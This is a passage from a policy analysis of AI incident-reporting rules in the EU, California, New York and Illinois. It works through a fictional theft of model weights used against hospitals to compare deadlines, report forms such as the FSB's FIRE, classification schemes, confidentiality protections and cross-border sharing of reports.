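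Among the AI rules, only the Code of Practice sets a full sequence of reporting deadlines. Developers that have signed it must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. METR lists what the reports must contain, including the root cause, the chain of events and the corrective measures. Article 73 lets a provider send an incomplete first report followed by a complete one, but sets no separate deadline for the complete one.

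California, New York and Illinois say only that a developer "may file an amended report" if it learns more, so a company could report an incident and never explain why it happened. The final report, the easiest stage to align, is therefore largely missing from the American laws. This could make agreement easier, because a state that wanted a final report could adopt the Code's 60 days without giving up a deadline of its own.

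### Version B, hour by hour

The timeline below covers only the developer's reports, and the last column gives the legal interpretation behind each entry. The timeline counts a day as 24 hours and ignores rules that extend a deadline to the end of the day or past a weekend. The developer has signed the Code and is subject to all three state laws, and Illinois uses the same definition of a critical safety incident as California. The hospitals recover their patient records, so the damage to critical infrastructure is not irreversible.

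| Time (UTC) | Hours since the attack | What happens or falls due | Reading assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 March, 09:00 | 0 | Criminals attack the hospitals | No AI law here uses an occurrence trigger |
| Wednesday 3 March, 09:00 | 48 | The developer sees a sign of the theft; the Code's five-day clock starts | A sign of copying is enough to make the developer "aware" |
| Thursday 4 March, 09:00 | 72 | The developer confirms its model's role; no state clock starts | It does not yet have reason to believe that anyone is hurt |
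| Friday 5 March, 09:00 | 96 | The developer learns of the death; the Code's ten-day clock and all the state clocks start | The theft is now a critical safety incident |
| Saturday 6 March, 09:00 | 120 | 24-hour warning due under all three state laws | The criminals still have the model, so the risk to life is imminent |
| Monday 8 March, 09:00 | 168 | Reports due in New York and Illinois; report on the theft due at the European AI Office | The 72 hours run from news of the death |
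| Monday 15 March, 09:00 | 336 | Report on the death due at the European AI Office | The ten days run from news of the death |
| Saturday 20 March, 09:00 | 456 | Report due in California | "Discovering" the incident means learning of the death |
| Monday 5 April, 09:00 | 840 | First update due at the European AI Office | The four weeks run from a first report filed on 8 March |

The 24-hour warning, the states' emergency rule, is the most worrying entry. It applies only to a "critical safety incident", and a theft of weights does not become one until somebody dies or is injured. On Wednesday the developer has a sign that somebody has copied its model, and on Thursday it knows that the attackers used the model against hospitals, but the 24-hour clock does not start until Friday, four days after the attack. One warning could plausibly satisfy all three laws, though, since each lets the developer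 choose an appropriate authority, such as a police force with jurisdiction.

Two of the assumptions could easily be wrong. A regulator might argue that anyone who knows criminals have shut down two hospital systems has reason to believe that patients were hurt. The 72 hours would then start on Thursday, and the reports to New York and Illinois would be due on Sunday 7 March. If the hospitals could not restore their records, the Code's two-day limit for critical infrastructure would also run from Thursday, and a report to the European AI Office would be due by Saturday 6 March.

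Public summaries of the state laws would give the developer the wrong dates. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee put the deadline at 15 days "of the incident", which would be Tuesday 16 March, four days before the actual deadline. Daniel Didech, who carried the Illinois bill in the state House, told the radio station Cities 92.9 that developers must report incidents within 72 hours "of them occurring", which would be Thursday 4 March, a day before the developer learns that anybody has died.

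The developer could avoid most of the complexity by sending every first report by Monday 8 March, since no law prohibits early reporting. The different deadlines matter more to the authorities. If the developer waits until each deadline, California will receive its report twelve days after New York, and the two reports may describe the same attack differently because the investigation will have progressed.

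It is also unclear when the reporting would end. The Code requires updates until the incident is resolved, but nobody can recall a stolen copy of a model, and the criminals could use it again years later. The developer might treat the incident as resolved once the hospitals are running and it has fixed the security flaw. The AI Office might reasonably want updates for as long as the copy is in use. The two would have to agree on an end date before the 60 days for the final report could begin.

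## Report forms and classification schemes

Authorities will probably find it easier to agree on a form for reporting incidents than on definitions or deadlines, because a shared form doesn't change who has to report or when. Financial authorities have already written one, and the OECD, the European Commission and several researchers have proposed forms for AI incidents.

### Definitions and taxonomies on a form

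A legal definition and a taxonomy can look alike on a report form because both can appear as tick boxes. The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act* (2025), a draft form for high-risk systems, has boxes for death, harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure and the other harms in the legal definition of a serious incident. If an event fits none of them, the provider probably has no duty to report it. The OECD's list of harm types also has a box for reputational harm, but that category doesn't create a duty to report.

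A conversion table may be all two authorities need if they receive the same report and sort it into different categories, but it does not help when one authority's definition leaves out the event, because that authority has no report to convert.

Conversion tables work well only from finer categories to coarser ones. "Death" on the Commission's form becomes "physical" harm on the OECD's, but an official who starts from "physical" cannot tell whether anybody died. Sometimes neither direction works well. For example, the EU has a single category for serious harm to health, which covers both mental and physical harm, while the OECD separates the two. A shared form should therefore record the facts, such as how many people died and what injuries others suffered, so that each authority can assign its own categories.

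### The format for banks

The Financial Stability Board's *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2025) contains the most detailed shared form, with 87 items for reporting cyberattacks and other operational failures at financial firms. Six items describe the report itself, and the rest fall into four groups. An item can be essential at one stage of reporting and optional at another.

| Part of the form | What it records | Items | Essential in first report | Essential in intermediate report | Essential in final report |
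|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message header | Version of the format, language, currency | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Reporting details | Who is reporting, to whom, and whom to contact | 18 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Incident details | What happened and when, how the firm found out, what it has done | 22 | 5 | 11 | 15 |
| Impact assessment | Severity, people and services affected, geographical spread | 29 | 1 | 9 | 14 |
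| Incident closure | Causes, lessons, supporting documents | 12 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | | 87 | 19 | 33 | 48 |

The first report has 19 items, but 13 of them identify the firm, its contacts, the recipients and the format, and a bank could prepare most of those 13 in advance. The other six are the stage of reporting, the status of the incident, a title, a description, the time of the report and a severity rating. The bank does not have to name the type of incident until the intermediate report, or a cause until the final one.

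FIRE sets no common triggers or deadlines. The bank can state which of each authority's criteria it has met, such as an expected loss of more than $1 million for one of them. Authorities with different thresholds can therefore use the same form and see why the bank is reporting.

Other items record which authorities have been told about the incident. Suppose a bank reports to a regulator in London on Monday and to one in Singapore on Tuesday. Tuesday's report names the Singapore regulator as the recipient and the London regulator as an earlier one, so officials in Singapore know whom to call. The London regulator may forward the report to a third authority only where the law and its agreements allow, and if it does, it adds its own name as the sender. The FSB also asks authorities to tell the bank when they forward a report.

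A bank can send one report to several authorities only if all of them are at the same reporting stage. If one authority requires a final report while another is still waiting for the initial report, the bank has to write two.

The bank can also give the incident a reference number, which the FSB intends for matching reports in different countries. This is probably the most useful item for authorities trying to tell whether reports describe the same event, yet it is optional at every stage.

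The FSB also published a machine-readable version and rules that software can use to check reports. The software can reject a final report on an incident that is still open, or a detection time earlier than the incident. Such checks would have caught the dates that some firms entered in money fields in DORA's first year.

### Who has taken it up

FIRE is voluntary, and the FSB will not collect reports itself. An authority can adopt all or part of the format, or just accept reports that follow it. Banks can also use it privately as a common format for filling in each authority's own form.

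The clearest uptake of FIRE is in the United Kingdom, where the Financial Conduct Authority, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Bank of England will apply joint reporting rules from 18 March 2027, according to the FCA's *Operational incident and third party reporting* (2026). The regulators tried to align those rules with both DORA and FIRE "where appropriate", according to the briefing *Operational incident and third party reporting incidents*. They also merged their three proposed forms into one, with fewer fields and more optional ones, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026). This is partial adoption at most. The Bank for International Settlements' summary *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2026), written ten months after the format was published, lists the format's features but no authority that uses it.

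Support for the idea seems broader than its use so far. The 16 responses to the Financial Stability Board's 2024 draft broadly backed its aims, and the Board then cut the number of items. It plans to hold a workshop with firms and authorities in 2027, two years after publication, to hear about problems and decide whether to revise the format. If the workshop takes place in the spring, the British regulators will have only a few weeks of experience to share.

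### Four forms for AI incidents

The OECD's reporting form is for anyone, including members of the public. To design it, Perset and colleagues began with 88 possible questions from four sources, including the AI Incident Database (a public collection of AI failures) and an OECD portal on product recalls. They kept the ten questions that appeared in at least three of the sources and added 19 to fill important gaps.

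Only seven of these 29 criteria are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's link to the incident, the person reporting, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. The date, the country and the system's name are optional. This is reasonable for a public form, because a user may not know which model a product runs on. But an authority could receive a report that meets all seven mandatory criteria and still not know which system failed, when or where. Perset and colleagues expect some authorities to make more criteria mandatory. For developers, the date, country and system name are the obvious ones to start with.

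The Commission's draft form for high-risk systems, which companies fill out, has fields for the dates when the incident happened, when it was detected, and when the provider realized it had to report. That last date would show an official whether a late report came from slow detection or slow legal analysis, which can't be determined from the forms required by the American state laws. The provider can also close a case as "non-reportable" in its final report, so it can report early and withdraw later. Another field lists the other bodies the provider has told and the law that required it to do so.

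The rest of the form fits AI less well. The Commission wants serial numbers, lot numbers and firmware versions, and in one place it calls the provider the "manufacturer". It may have adapted a form for physical products such as medical devices. There is no field for how independently the system was acting or for the logs the provider kept. In its draft guidance, the Commission aims to align its monitoring with the OECD's framework "wherever possible", but the two forms have little in common beyond the types of harm. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) invited comments on how the duty overlaps with other reporting rules, so the final form may differ.

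The European Commission published a separate form for general-purpose models on 4 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, 2025). It follows the Code of Practice, which act legal breaks down into nine items. Seven belong in the first report: the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence, the company's response, and any steps it recommends to the authorities. The root cause and any related near misses can come later. If the developer doesn't yet know something, it says so in the report. Act legal would expect a clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, which implies that the form lacks one.

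Dixon and Frase proposed another set of components in 2025 for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Sidhu and colleagues compared these components with the OECD's form and one of the Commission's. They cite the Commission's form for general-purpose models but describe the fields of its high-risk form.

| | OECD | Commission, high-risk systems | Commission, general-purpose models | CSET |
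|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | First known occurrence (optional) | Start, end, detection, and awareness of the duty to report | Start and end, or best estimates | A timeline |
| System | Name and version (optional), task, autonomy, links between several AI systems | EU database number, serial and batch numbers, software and firmware versions | The model involved | Technical documents that describe the system, the model and the data |
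| Cause | Tick boxes such as direct cause, human error and misuse, with optional questions on data and model | Free text first, root cause in the final report | Chain of events first, root cause later | Detailed categories from the start |
| Impact | Type and severity of harm; numbers optional | Type of harm and estimated number of users affected | The harm and the people affected | Severity, including whether the harm can be undone and how often it occurs |

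Sidhu and colleagues trace the differences to a lack of agreement about what reports are for. An authority that only wants to spot cases worth investigating needs a few facts quickly, while one that hopes to find causes from the reports alone needs technical detail that a developer may not have for weeks. Asking for that detail at the start would produce guesses, so the Commission's approach of leaving root causes until later seems better for a first report.

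The Commission's count of "users affected" is a more serious weakness. In the fictional case, the patient who died never used the model, so on a literal reading the developer could correctly enter zero.

"End date" is also ambiguous. Sidhu and colleagues point out that it could mean the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. Their proposed form uses the day the system returned to normal. That works for a faulty product but not for version B, where the stolen copy worked normally throughout and the criminals still have it.

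Otherwise, their form improves on the official ones in a few simple ways. The reporter must name the model and its version, and must mark each date as known, estimated or unknown. The authority gives the incident a number that links later reports to the first. This works within one country, but a developer that reports to five authorities would get five numbers for the same incident. The company's own reference number, as in FIRE, would work better for matching reports across borders.

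### Sorting incidents by cause and by harm

The main schemes for sorting incident reports come from researchers who study public incident databases, and the schemes use different criteria. The AI Risk Repository, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has two lists. Its cause list records whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and when it happened. Its domain list places each case in one of seven areas, which have 24 subdivisions in total.

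CSET's harm framework separates tangible harm, which is observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm. It also distinguishes harm that has happened from harm that may happen. The Goals, Methods and Failures scheme (GMF) records the system's purpose (such as recognizing faces), the technology it used, and the technical fault that caused the failure. The coder marks each label as "known" or "potential".

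Two careful people can follow the same scheme and still disagree, because the categories overlap and an incident has more than one side. These are defensible answers for version B:

| Scheme | One coder | Another coder |
|---|---|---|
| MIT causes | A human caused the harm, because criminals chose the targets | An AI caused it, because the model carried out the attack |
| MIT domains | Malicious use | Security, because the case began with the theft of the weights |
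| CSET harm framework | Tangible harm to health | Tangible harm to health, plus the hospitals' financial losses |
| GMF | No technical fault, because the model did what the criminals wanted | A potential fault in the safeguards against such requests |

The disagreement matters little if a database keeps both answers, but it makes comparisons between countries misleading. If German officials code such cases as malicious use and American officials code them as security failures, the two countries will appear to have different problems. Before comparing totals, authorities could have two people code the same sample of incidents and publish how often they agree.

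FIRE avoids a common source of confusion by separating events from causes. The FSB found that many authorities' lists of incident types mix the two. "Phishing", for example, is a way into a system, while "data breach" is what happens afterwards. FIRE has five types of event and a separate list of 27 causes. A bank can name several causes and mark each as root or contributory. A coder with that option in version B would not have to choose between the theft and the criminals' attack.

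Categories also go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues note that a list of AI methods drawn up before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". But if authorities keep changing the list, they can't compare one year with the next. The AI Incident Database hosts several schemes rather than one, but its editors have not applied any of them to every incident. Authorities that keep the original facts can at least reclassify old reports when the categories change.

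### What an AI report needs that FIRE lacks

FIRE's lists of event types, resources and causes have no entry for AI. If a bank's chatbot gave thousands of customers false information, the bank might tick "information disorder" as the event and a design or testing failure as the cause. An official searching the reports for AI failures would miss the incident unless the bank mentioned AI in the description.

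FIRE has items for the service that failed but none for the model behind it or the model's version. An authority that learns a model gave dangerous answers needs the version number to know whether a later version has the same fault.

The OECD's form has a question about how widely a system is in use, but neither it nor the European Commission's high-risk form has a field for other products built on the same model. That field would do more than any other to turn a report from one country into a warning for others. A developer usually knows which customers have access to a model, but a hospital or a bank doesn't.

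The OECD classifies an AI system's autonomy into four levels, from systems that only advise people to systems that act without them. The degree of autonomy can affect whether a cyberattack falls under California's catastrophe clause.

To reconstruct a failure, investigators need logs of what users typed, what the model did and who changed its settings, but companies may routinely delete or overwrite them. FIRE lets a bank attach files, but it has no item for which logs exist, who holds them and how long they will last. Under the Code of Practice, developers must keep their incident documentation for at least five years. A form should record that the logs exist without including them, because users' conversations can be very private.

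Like DORA's thresholds, FIRE measures impact mostly from the reporting firm's perspective. Its top severity rating, "extreme", is for incidents that threaten the firm's survival or the orderly working of its sector. FIRE has no item for deaths or injuries.

The FSB asks authorities that want full alignment with FIRE to add nothing of their own, so they could not add these items to it. A short AI supplement, attached to FIRE in finance and to other forms elsewhere, would avoid the conflict. Financial firms may need one soon. In 2025, over 40% of the cyber incidents reported to the FCA involved a third party, and the FSB suggests that firms have their suppliers report to them in FIRE. If an AI developer reported to a bank this way, the report would have no field for the model. The 2027 workshop would be a good time to agree on a supplement.

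### A first report for version B

The report below combines items from several forms. The developer sends it on Monday 8 March 2027 at 08:00 UTC, an hour before the deadlines in New York and Illinois. The Code allows a developer to group similar incidents if it meets the earliest deadline, so the theft and the death can probably go in one report.

| Item | Entry | Where a similar item exists |
|---|---|---|
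| Stage and status | First report; incident open | FIRE; Commission, high-risk |
| Company's reference | 2027-014 | FIRE |
| Recipients | European AI Office; California Office of Emergency Services; DIGIT, New York; Illinois emergency management agency and Attorney General | FIRE |
| Already told | New York State Police, Saturday 6 March | FIRE; Commission, high-risk |
| Date of the theft | Unknown | Sidhu and colleagues |
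| Date of the attack | Monday 1 March, 09:00 UTC (known) | All |
| Dates of discovery | Sign of the theft, 3 March; model's role, 4 March; death, 5 March; each at 09:00 UTC | Commission, high-risk, in part |
| What happened | Criminals used a stolen copy of the model to shut down hospital systems in Germany and New York | All |
| Harm | One patient dead in Germany (known); other injuries unknown | OECD |
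| Model | Name and version number | OECD; Sidhu and colleagues |
| Other products on this model | The company's chatbot and 212 customers' products; no sign that the attackers used any of them | None |
| Autonomy | Unknown, because the criminals ran the copy on their own machines | OECD |
| Suspected cause | Theft of the weights; method of entry unknown | All |
| Logs | Access records for the stored weights, preserved; none of the criminals' use of the copy | Commission, general-purpose, in part |
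| Action so far | Restricted access to the weights; investigation under way | All |
| Advice to authorities | Warn other hospitals | Commission, general-purpose |
| Next update | By 5 April | FIRE; Commission, high-risk |

The developer can complete most of this a week after the attack, and the entries it cannot complete are useful too. Because the date of the theft is unknown, officials can see that the criminals may have had the model for months and used it elsewhere. Because the report lists five recipients, officials in Illinois can ask the AI Office what it knows instead of sending the developer the same questions.

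In version A, the developer would know much more. It could preserve the criminals' conversations with the model, say how much of the attack they directed themselves, and look for other accounts that behaved the same way. But California and New York require no report there, so the fuller report would go only to the AI Office.

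## Protecting reported information and sharing it across borders

In its first report on version B, the developer tells officials that somebody copied its model, that it does not know how they got in, and that a patient has died. Officials need these facts to protect other hospitals. But a regulator could also use them to fine the developer, and another thief could use them to look for the same weakness. How openly a company reports may depend on how it expects the information to be used. Whether officials in other countries see the report depends on the rules that bind the authority holding it.

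### What a report can cost

| Risk to the company or employee | Protection | What the protection does |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator uses the report to impose a penalty | Limit on use in enforcement | Stops officials from basing a penalty on facts they know only from the report |
| Somebody sues the company | Liability shield, or a bar on using the report as evidence | A shield blocks lawsuits over the act of reporting; a bar keeps the report out of court |
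| A journalist or competitor requests the report | Public-records exemption | Lets officials refuse |
| Officials leak trade secrets | Confidentiality duty | Forbids them to reveal what they learn in their work |
| The company sends its lawyers' advice to an authority and can no longer keep it secret in court | Preserved legal privilege | Lets the company go on withholding the advice from its opponents |
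| Attackers learn of a weakness before the company fixes it | Secure storage and delayed release | Keeps technical details away from the public until a fix exists |
| The report breaches users' privacy | Removal of personal data | Keeps the company within privacy law |
| Rivals that exchange reports face a competition investigation | Competition-law clearance | Exempts defined kinds of information from competition law |
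| An employee who reports loses their job | Ban on retaliation, or anonymity | Lets the employee sue the employer, or hides who spoke |

Most of these protections cover only the report, so the company is still answerable for the incident. If a law keeps a developer's report out of court, a patient's family can still sue over poor security and demand the developer's internal records. Immunity, which spares a company from punishment for what it did, is a much bigger concession.

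Anonymity does little to protect frontier developers, because there are so few of them. It does more to protect an employee of a company with thousands of staff.

### What the AI laws protect

The EU AI Act relies on a general duty of confidentiality. Under *Article 78*, the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who applies the Act must protect trade secrets (including source code), inspections, court proceedings and national security. They may request only "strictly necessary" data, must keep it secure, and must delete it when they no longer need it. They can still issue warnings, so the AI Office could alert hospitals to the stolen model while keeping the developer's technical details secret.

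The stated purpose of the EU AI Act's confidentiality duty is "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities (Recital 167). That purpose does not include encouraging companies to report, and Article 78 does not stop the AI Office from using a developer's own report as evidence for a fine. The article also contains no outright exemption from the EU's public-access law, though officials can refuse to release documents if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest favours release.

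In *Secrecy Without Oversight*, the lawyer Gauci (2025) argues that Article 78 already protects companies too much. The Act does not define "strictly necessary", and Gauci thinks a firm can obstruct a regulator merely by asserting a trade secret. The EU's Court of Justice rejected that tactic under data protection law in February 2025, when it held that an authority or a court, not the credit-scoring company itself, must weigh secrecy against a person's right to an explanation.

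Gauci's criticism applies more to documents that a regulator requests than to incident reports. Article 78 restricts officials. It doesn't allow a developer to omit facts from a report that Article 55 requires. But Gauci's proposal to give companies 30 days to justify a confidentiality claim would help with reports too, because an authority that wanted to share a report would soon know which parts were really secret. In an emergency, though, 30 days would be far too long.

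California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public-records law, along with developers' assessments of the risks from using their models internally and reports from employees. The Legislature reasoned that publication could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The law also limits access to staff with a "specific need to know", but only for reports related to internal use of a model. That limit would not cover a report on version B, in which criminals used the model.

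The public gets an annual summary with anonymized totals, starting in 2027 in California and in 2028 in New York. If only one or two companies file in a year, that year's summary may have to be very vague to keep the companies' identities secret.

SB 53 contains no liability shield, no clause on legal privilege and no limit on enforcement, so the Attorney General could use a developer's report to build a case against that developer. New York's RAISE Act has a similar public-records exemption and the same gaps, judging by the clauses that the insurance publisher IRMI sets out. The act does not let private individuals sue over violations of it, but it leaves existing legal rights alone, so the patient's family could still bring an ordinary negligence claim. The developer could argue that the thieves were to blame.

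California does more for employees than New York. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company if they reasonably believe the developer has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the employee who made the report. If an employee sues and shows that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway.

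Only general employment law protects an engineer in another department. The same is true of a safety researcher who calls a German authority, because the list of people an employee may tell does not include foreign officials. Whistleblower protections are common in frontier AI rules, but the RAISE Act has none, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

### Stronger protection for reports of cyberattacks

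The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) is a US federal law on reports of cyberattacks from organizations such as power companies and hospitals. They report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The section of the US Code called *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government* gives those reports much stronger protection than either state gives AI reports:

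- No federal, state, local or tribal government may regulate or punish the company using information it obtained solely from the report.
- Nobody may sue the company merely for filing it.
- No American court or regulator may admit the report as evidence, or any document that the company created solely to prepare it.
- The company keeps its legal privilege and its trade-secret protection.
- Federal, state and local public-records laws do not apply.
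- The agency must remove the victim's identity before it passes information from the report to infrastructure operators or the public.

Federal officials may use the information only for listed purposes, which include finding security weaknesses, responding to specific threats of death or serious harm, and prosecuting the attackers. They may also use reports when writing new cybersecurity rules, so although a company escapes a penalty, its industry may face stricter requirements.

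The evidence rule does not protect a company's security logs and internal emails, because they predate the report. A court can still order the company to produce them. A plaintiff has to prove the case from those records, which is harder but often possible.

CIRCIA's main protection for reported information has an exception. If a regulator accepts CIRCIA reports in place of its own, it may use the information to take action against the company. The company avoids filing a second report but loses that protection. The exception is fair to regulators, who would otherwise give up evidence by agreeing to simplify paperwork, but companies may not welcome every arrangement that lets one report serve several authorities.

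CIRCIA would not protect the developer's reports to California, New York or the EU, because it protects only reports to the federal agency. Its limits also bind only American governments, so it would not stop a German regulator from using a report it received.

### Sharing between developers

Other frontier developers may need to hear about a theft of model weights before any authority does, since the same thieves could be targeting their systems. But because these developers compete with each other, competition authorities may suspect that those sharing information are also coordinating in other ways.

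In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share indicators of a cyber threat with each other or with the federal government, as Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) explains. An indicator could be, for example, the internet address an attacker used.

The law's permanent authority expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods. It has lapsed twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The current extension ends on 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want an extension through 2035, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026).

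A long extension has support in both parties, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked it because he wants the law to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Although the dispute isn't about whether companies should share threat data, it leaves their lawyers unable to say whether the protection will exist next month.

It is also unclear how much AI information the law covers. It fairly clearly covers the route that thieves took into a developer's network. Whether it covers a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards is less clear, because the network may be working normally. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, told Roll Call that the existing definitions could arguably cover much of what is needed for AI. He would still update them to include threats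 such as distillation attacks, in which somebody copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

Developers also have their own channel. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023 by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities of frontier models. In version B this could be the quickest way to warn other laboratories, since no official has to process the warning first.

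The Forum is a poor substitute for reports to authorities, though. Its agreement gives officials no right to see what members tell each other, and outsiders cannot easily check how much the members share. A private agreement also cannot override competition law, so the members need a law like the 2015 act or strict limits on what they discuss.

### Candour and impunity

The Indian government has proposed a national database of AI incidents, with no penalties for those who report to it. India already requires organizations to report cyberattacks, so the database could collect incidents that nobody is yet required to report.

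The argument for this design is that officials depend on what companies choose to tell them. Much of the evidence about an AI incident sits in the developer's records, and a developer that expects a fine has a reason to read the law narrowly. In version B, its lawyers could argue on Thursday that nothing yet supports a "reasonable belief" that anybody is hurt. A developer that risked no penalty by reporting might call the authorities. The argument is stronger for near misses, because an authority is unlikely to find out about one that a company doesn't report.

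The first argument against such protection is that it could be unfair to victims. Suppose the developer had ignored warnings about its security for a year before the theft. If reporting brought full immunity, the developer could escape any penalty by filing a report, and competitors that had spent money on security would question whether the expense had been worthwhile. If the report were also kept secret, the patient's family might not know that an AI model was involved or whose model it was, and without knowing whom to sue, they could make little use of a right to sue.

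Scrutiny alone may also prevent harm. Kesari found that identity theft complaints fell where companies had to report cyber incidents to state attorneys general, which fits this view, although nobody has shown that fear of the attorneys general was the reason.

Supporters and critics of penalty-free reporting disagree partly because they have different incidents in mind. A government can reasonably compel a report about a death or stolen model weights, and punish a company that conceals it, because such events often come to light in other ways. It is unlikely to succeed in compelling reports of near misses, so it has to offer companies something in return for them. India's approach suits near misses. For serious harm, a rule like CIRCIA's seems better, because it protects the contents of the report while still allowing investigation of the company's conduct. The authority could separately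 tell victims that a model played a part, much as data protection law often requires companies to tell people about a leak of their data.

China takes another middle course by giving lighter penalties to companies that report on their own initiative. It does not promise this leniency in advance, so a company still has to guess how an official will treat it.

There is little evidence that legal protection makes companies report more. The lapses of the 2015 act are only a weak test. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term extension, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting to share. This is one person's impression, and companies may have kept sharing because they expected the protection to return, as it did after each lapse. If he is right, protection matters most to companies without an established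 habit of sharing, such as AI developers.

Financial firms told the FSB that they wanted a safe harbour, but they would benefit from one even if it didn't make them more honest. Aviation has a longer record of protecting people who report, and gives limited immunity to staff who do so in confidence. However, companies may not respond to such protection in the same way as individual pilots, who could lose their licences.

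The AI laws will soon make a better test possible because the same developers must report to both the EU and American states, sometimes about the same incident. If one authority added a limit on enforcement and the others did not, researchers could compare how early and how fully each developer reported to each authority. They would need access to the reports, which the current rules keep secret.

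### Agreements between authorities

In the FSB's 2022 survey, financial authorities gave two main obstacles to sharing incident reports with each other. They lacked a law or agreement that set the terms for sharing, and they were unsure how the recipient would treat protected information. The FSB found fewer problems where such a law or agreement existed and the information stayed within its terms. This suggests that the obstacles have practical solutions, at least among authorities that want to cooperate.

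Sharing information across borders is difficult partly because it depends on authorities' willingness to cooperate. The FSB calls sharing arrangements "appetite-driven", and most authorities prefer to make them one partner at a time. Separate agreements are inefficient, but they let an authority share more with the partners it trusts. Groups of authorities also sign joint agreements, usually when they already know each other well.

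The preference for separate agreements between pairs of authorities requires more negotiation as the number of authorities grows. The developer's report on version B goes to five offices, which would need ten agreements to connect every pair. If five more governments set up reporting systems, the total would be 45. The FSB suggests that authorities could write model clauses together, which would let each choose its partners without negotiating every agreement from scratch.

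Singapore's central bank shares information through two-party agreements. It began a pilot exchange of cybersecurity information with Hong Kong in 2017, then signed separate memoranda with the US Treasury and with French and British authorities. These agreements set rules for handling the information and specify when an authority needs written consent before passing it on. Authorities commonly mark each item under the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels in which red restricts information to the people who received it directly.

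Personal data can stay out of most exchanges. According to the FSB, authorities usually need that level of detail only when they discuss the technical response to an incident. An official in Berlin who wants to know whether other hospitals are at risk needs the model's name and the method of attack, but not users' conversations.

Authorities also need a safe way to send the reports. The FSB found that unencrypted email was the most common way for banks to report a cyber incident. Reporting a stolen model this way could be disastrous, because thieves still inside the developer's network might read the report and learn how much the developer knows. The FSB recommends secure portals or encryption, with a backup channel. California also has to protect the reports it receives through its online portal, since an archive of the weaknesses at every frontier laboratory would be an obvious target.

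### From California to Germany

The rules on passing a report to another government differ more than the rules on keeping it from the public.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may receive a report | The Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies" | "Other governmental entities" | Authorities within the EU; regulators elsewhere if a confidentiality arrangement exists |
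| What officials weigh first | They must "strongly consider" trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security | They may consider the same risks | Whether the exchange is necessary and fits international and trade agreements |
| Protection after the transfer | None in SB 53 | Exemption from New York's public-records law | The foreign regulator must offer adequate confidentiality |

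California probably cannot legally send the developer's report on version B directly to Germany. SB 53 lists who may receive such reports, and foreign governments are not on the list. The statute does not use the word "only", so a court could read the list as examples, but a cautious official would not rely on that.

California could send the report to the federal government, which could pass it to Germany under federal rules. SB 53's exemption would not cover the federal copy, because it applies only to California's public-records law. Federal officials could still withhold trade secrets under the Freedom of Information Act, but they would have to justify doing so. New York, with the same report on file, could probably send it to Germany directly, because its law does not limit "governmental entities" to American ones. New York's exemption would not bind German officials either.

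In this case Germany would not have to wait for an American state, because the developer sends the same report to the AI Office at the same time, and Article 78 lets the AI Office share it with member states. The gap in California's law matters more for countries outside the EU. If the criminals had also attacked a hospital in Toronto, neither the EU's rules nor the state laws would require the developer to tell Canadian officials. California would know about the theft but have no clear power to tell Canada. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, predicts that many governments will want incident reports when models cause serious harm within their borders.

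If California did gain that power, it would need terms for using it, and the hardest would concern punishment. German prosecutors generally have to investigate when they learn of a probable crime, and Article 78 does not change duties under national criminal law. California therefore could not assure the developer that Germany would use the report only to protect hospitals. It could instead tell developers in advance which governments might receive a report and for what purposes, and require written consent before anyone passes it on.

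CIRCIA has a useful model for the remaining terms. A US federal agency that receives a cyber incident report must pass it to the cybersecurity agency within 24 hours, and the cybersecurity agency must follow any stricter secrecy rules that bound the first agency. If two countries agreed on the same principle, a report would not lose protection when it crossed the border.

Information also needs to flow from the EU to California. The AI Office will receive updates and a final report, but California may receive only the first report. To share the later ones, the AI Office would need a confidentiality arrangement with California, and it might doubt that the state could honour one. SB 53's exemption covers reports that developers submit to the state under that law, not copies sent by the AI Office. Another exemption might apply, but California could remove the doubt by amending SB 53 to protect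 reports it receives from foreign authorities and to add those authorities to the law's list of recipients.

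## Which reporting systems outside AI have produced useful data

The AI reporting laws are too new to judge by results, so the best evidence comes from industries that have collected incident reports for decades. A system's data is useful here if it led someone to change a design, rule or warning, allowed comparisons of how often things go wrong, or revealed a danger early. Collecting many reports is not enough, and neither is helping to hold a company accountable, since a report can justify a fine without teaching other companies anything.

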